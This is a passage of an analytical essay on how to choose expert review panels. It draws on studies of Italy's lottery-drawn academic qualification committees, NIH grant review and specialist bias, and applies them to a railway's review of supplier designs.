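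The ministry then numbered the volunteers in alphabetical order, and a computer shuffled the numbers in a public draw. Officials worked down the list, skipping anyone whose university already had a seat. If a field had several large subfields, each of those also had to have a seat. About 9 per cent of the people drawn resigned, and officials replaced them using the same procedure.

In the first round, the fifth examiner came from a separate list of researchers in other OECD countries. They should have been less beholden to local academic schools, but in 20 fields too few volunteered. Those who served wrote reports about 20 per cent shorter than their Italian colleagues' reports. The ministry dropped the requirement in later rounds. A railway that hopes to enlarge its pool with engineers from abroad may have similar trouble.

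Each committee served for two years and agreed its criteria before opening the applications. A candidate needed four of the five votes. The ministry published every vote and every report, so supervisors could see who had opposed their candidates. In the first round, 86 per cent of decisions were unanimous, which could reflect real agreement or a reluctance to stand out.

### What a better-published examiner adds

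Makany and Zinovyeva studied 685 of these committees, formed between 2012 and 2021, and the roughly 10,000 eligible professors who volunteered. By chance, some committees had more accomplished members than others drawn from similar pools. The researchers measured accomplishment by how many articles a professor had published in high-impact journals over the previous ten years. The first round attracted about 69,000 applications, and the researchers followed its candidates for a decade.

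Replacing one average examiner with one whose record was a standard deviation stronger lowered the qualification rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 37 per cent. The stronger committees gave less weight to how much a candidate had published and more to where the work had appeared.

Candidates' later careers help distinguish a committee that judges more accurately from one that is only stricter. If a committee only raises its standard, the people who pass will have better careers on average, but so will the people who fail, because they now include some fairly good candidates. If it ranks candidates more accurately, only those who pass should do better. The results fit the second pattern. With one stronger examiner, successful candidates' work received more citations over the next ten years and rejected candidates' work received fewer. Successful candidates for associate professor were also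 about 1 percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, from a base of 17 per cent. Makany and Zinovyeva estimate that selection improves overall by 6 to 7 per cent for each examiner replaced.

The candidates compared had similar records, so the stronger examiners seem to have noticed something that wasn't reflected in publication counts. They may also have shared the tastes of the profession's mainstream, which would later cite and promote the people they chose. We therefore can't use citations and promotions to distinguish good judgement from an accurate sense of what is fashionable.

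Part of the benefit came through the other examiners. Serving with one stronger colleague made an examiner 1.8 points less likely to vote for a candidate, nearly as large as the 2.3-point difference associated with the examiner's own record. It also led examiners to write somewhat longer reports with less common words, which the researchers take as a sign of effort. Examiners may work harder when someone they admire will read their reports, but they may also defer to that person, which helps only when that person is right.

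The first very accomplished member made the most difference. Committees with one member from the top quarter of their field were 4.2 percentage points less likely to qualify a candidate than committees with none. The difference was 7.3 points with two such members and 8.6 with three or more.

The study shows how much a draw leaves to chance, but all its committees were drawn by lot, so it can't show whether standing or appointed committees would have chosen better professors. An honest official who could fill every seat with someone a standard deviation better might gain several times the 6 to 7 per cent, but would also be deciding which schools of thought were represented on the committee.

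### Papers not written

Each committee considered an average of about 270 candidates between 2012 and 2018. Examiners told Makany and Zinovyeva informally that the work took each of them 200 to 300 hours over the two years. That is 45 to 70 minutes per candidate, including meetings and writing the report. Italian members received no fee, though they could ask for a lighter teaching load.

To measure how serving affected professors' work, the researchers compared those drawn by lot with others in the same pool who were not drawn. Over three years, those who served produced about 1.5 fewer publications, or a fifth of a normal year's output. They also supervised about 0.4 fewer doctoral graduates in the long run. This drop appeared only after four years, presumably because busy examiners had taken on fewer new students.

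Examiners lost publications mainly in the social sciences and humanities, especially if they wrote alone or with one or two others. In the sciences the loss was too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because members of large teams could pass work to their colleagues. If so, some of the extra work fell on colleagues who had never volunteered. The best-published quarter lost about 2.2 publications each, compared with 0.6 for other examiners in teams of average size. Most of the lost publications would have been in less prestigious journals or other formats, so research probably suffered less than one would expect from the count alone.

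The share of eligible professors who volunteered also fell, from about half in 2012 to about 35 per cent in 2021. Professors' own experience of serving explains little of this decline. Among examiners with a team of average size, serving reduced the chance of volunteering again by about 1.4 percentage points for those with an average record and by 2.6 points for those with a record one standard deviation stronger. Most eligible professors had never served, though they may have heard about the workload from those who had.

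When the pool shrinks, those who remain are likely to serve more often. The average Italian pool had 26 volunteers, each with a 19 per cent chance of serving. If that pool shrank to 18, in line with the fall in volunteering, the chance would rise to 28 per cent. More people would then have a reason to leave, and anyone who wanted to influence the committee would have fewer people to win over.

A draw shares the work of reviewing among more people. Suppose the railway reviews twelve designs a year and each takes five engineers 40 hours. Members of a standing committee would spend 480 hours each, while engineers drawn from a pool of sixty would average 40. But if each newcomer needs ten extra hours to learn to read the supplier's files, fresh panels will spend up to 600 hours a year on learning, while a standing committee will spend 50 hours once. Italy's two-year terms were a compromise, since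 examiners learned the job once and then assessed hundreds of candidates.

The burden was one of the arguments for ending the system. A document from the Parlamento italiano on the reform bill described the committees' work as long and absorbing, and said it kept professors from their main duties. It also described a national review as redundant when universities would assess the same people again. Parliament passed the reform in July 2026 (Il Post, *È stata approvata la riforma dei concorsi universitari proposta dal governo*, 2026). The reform replaces the national qualification with set requirements for research output and scientific standing (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026).

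Checking whether candidates meet such requirements is much quicker than judging whether their work is good. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026), in *Reclutamento universitario*, argue that having experts actually read a few of a candidate's works matters more than applying numerical thresholds. Makany and Zinovyeva's results support them, because the better-published examiners' assessments improved on the measurable record and their reports were, if anything, less likely to mention citation counts or the h-index. The universities' own committees could still do that reading, but a department that wants to promote its own candidate has less reason to read rivals' work carefully.

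### The specialist who likes her own field

Publication records are a poor guide to whether a reviewer understands a particular proposal. The people who understand it best often work on the same problem, so they may gain if it succeeds.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li measured both effects in almost 100,000 NIH grant applications. The committees combined 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, with 10 to 20 temporary members called in as needed. The two groups had similar scientific records, but the permanent members had more influence. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She compared applicants whose applications were reviewed at the same meeting and who were related to the same total number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent ones.

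Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would. But committees with such members were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in those members' area. Li could judge the quality of even rejected applications because applicants for these large grants often submitted nearly finished research and published it soon afterwards, whether or not they won funding.

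Li estimated that treating these applicants as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 per cent. She is more cautious in the abstract of the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), where she writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a field that looks like a club may put off newcomers. Her figures can't include people who were put off and never applied.

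A rule that excluded every reviewer with any connection to a candidate would treat having cited the candidate's work the same as having supervised them. Citation is a much looser connection, and in Spain supervision mostly brought candidates favours.

Li's model of the committee's problem shows when a biased specialist is still worth hearing. The committee can fund an application or spend the money on an alternative worth U. The specialist has a better idea of the application's value, Q, than other reviewers do, but she gains a private benefit B if the committee funds it. She therefore recommends it whenever she expects that

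Q > U − B

The committee should follow her advice as long as the applications she recommends are worth more than U on average, and ignore it once B is too large for that to be true.

In this invented example, applications are worth between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and the alternative is worth 60. The specialist can see an application's exact value. A neutral outsider can judge only whether it belongs in the top or bottom half, and is right three times out of four. The last column shows how much the committee gains per application by following the advice instead of always choosing the alternative.

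| Reviewer | Share recommended | Average value of those recommended | Gain per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral outsider | 50% | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| Specialist, no bias | 40% | 80 | 8 |
| Specialist, B = 20 | 60% | 70 | 6 |
| Specialist, B = 38 | 78% | 61 | 0.78 |

The specialist remains more useful than the outsider until B reaches about 37, at which point she recommends anything worth more than 23. The example overstates her usefulness, because no real reviewer knows an application's exact value. It also makes no distinction between kinds of mistake. A grant agency can survive funding a few mediocre projects, but a railway that approves an unsafe design may kill people, so it should tolerate much less bias in favour of approval.

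### When specialists are harsher

Specialists may also be too hard on their own field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers from the school, only some of whom worked on the disease in question. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. A librarian coded each proposal with standard medical keywords, which the team compared with the keywords on each reviewer's publications.

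Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a difference of about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant reviewers. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone, instead of by the average of all reviewers' scores, would have moved them by about 32 places on average.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give harsher scores because they notice more faults. Specialists protecting their own interests might have reacted especially strongly to the proposals closest to their own work, or to close proposals that were also highly original, but neither pattern appeared. The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show that the harsher scores were more accurate.

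Li's specialists favoured work close to their own, while the medical school's specialists marked it down. The NIH reviewers in Li's study knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications as a committee, whereas the medical school's reviewers worked alone on anonymous outlines of about six pages. Specialists may see more faults in both settings but forgive them when they know whose work it is or can argue for their field in a meeting. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

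Based on the experiment, when a grant panel assigns proposals at random, one that happens to get three specialists could score up to a point lower than an equally good one that gets three outsiders. Conferences that randomise assignments accept slightly worse matches between reviewers and papers, but they also need to keep the match about equally close for every paper. For each proposal, an organiser could draw one reviewer by lot from people close to its subject and two from people further from it.

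Both specialists and outsiders also gave lower scores to highly original proposals. Most of this effect came from the most original fifth of proposals. Bringing in reviewers from neighbouring fields may therefore not help unusual ideas.

### Who should step aside

Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019), in *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*, found that connections carried another kind of information in Italy's first national round. Candidates registered before the draw and could withdraw after seeing who was on the committee. Those who drew a co-author, colleague or former supervisor were 3 percentage points less likely to go ahead, but 4.5 points more likely to qualify.

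The people who withdrew tended to have weak records, and many did better the following year before the same committee. Their connections had probably given them a better idea of their chances, perhaps in private. This spared the examiners some hopeless applications, but it also gave connected candidates an unfair advantage, since anyone who failed had to wait two years to try again. A committee could give all candidates some of this help by publishing detailed criteria and allowing time to withdraw.

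About 15 per cent of candidates had a co-author or colleague on the committee. Fields received an average of 375 applications, so that is more than fifty candidates per field on average, and barring everyone with a tie would have been even less practical than in Spain. Committees could have asked members to step aside for particular candidates, but only three did so in the first round.

When a reviewer steps aside, a design's chance of approval also changes. If each of five independent reviewers has an 80 per cent chance of favouring a design, it gets at least four votes 74 per cent of the time. If one reviewer withdraws and the railway still requires four votes, the chance falls to 41 per cent. Requiring three votes out of four raises it to 82 per cent. Real reviewers influence one another, so the differences would usually be smaller, but drawing a substitute for that one decision is fairer.

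### Keeping the knowledge in the room

An organiser can raise the standard of the whole pool by setting a stricter threshold, but this leaves fewer people to share the work, and they are the people whose research suffers most from time spent reviewing. A stricter threshold can also strengthen a faction, as the railway's narrower eligibility rule did for the supplier's staff. This could easily happen in a university discipline where the dominant school also controls the leading journals.

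A stratified draw can guarantee some expertise without removing anyone from the pool. Judging by the Italian figures, nearly four in ten volunteers were in the top quarter of their field. If ten of 26 volunteers are in that quarter, an ordinary draw of five will include none of them only 7 per cent of the time. The organiser could reserve a seat for one of the ten, but this would raise each one's chance of serving from 19 to 24 per cent. Redrawing the whole panel whenever it includes none of them would raise that chance to only about 21 per cent. Redrawing would therefore call on the busiest people less often than reserving a seat, and would keep the panel harder to predict.

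Reserving a seat works less well when only three or four people have the knowledge, as with the railway's cybersecurity specialists. The railway could instead let them advise a drawn panel without voting. This resembles Li's model, in which the reviewer only recommends and the committee decides. Such advice works best if the panel knows what the adviser stands to gain.

An adviser's list of faults is more useful to the panel than her overall opinion. The five engineers can ask for test data to check her claim that a relay fails at low temperatures, but they can only trust her if she says the design is sound. The railway could also hear from a second specialist who trained in a rival method. In Italy, the accomplished examiners who raised their colleagues' standards had votes, and nobody has tested whether an adviser without a vote would have the same effect.

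Advising also takes time. If one specialist advises every panel, the supplier again has only one person to persuade. If four specialists are qualified, the railway can draw a different adviser for each design and pay for their hours.
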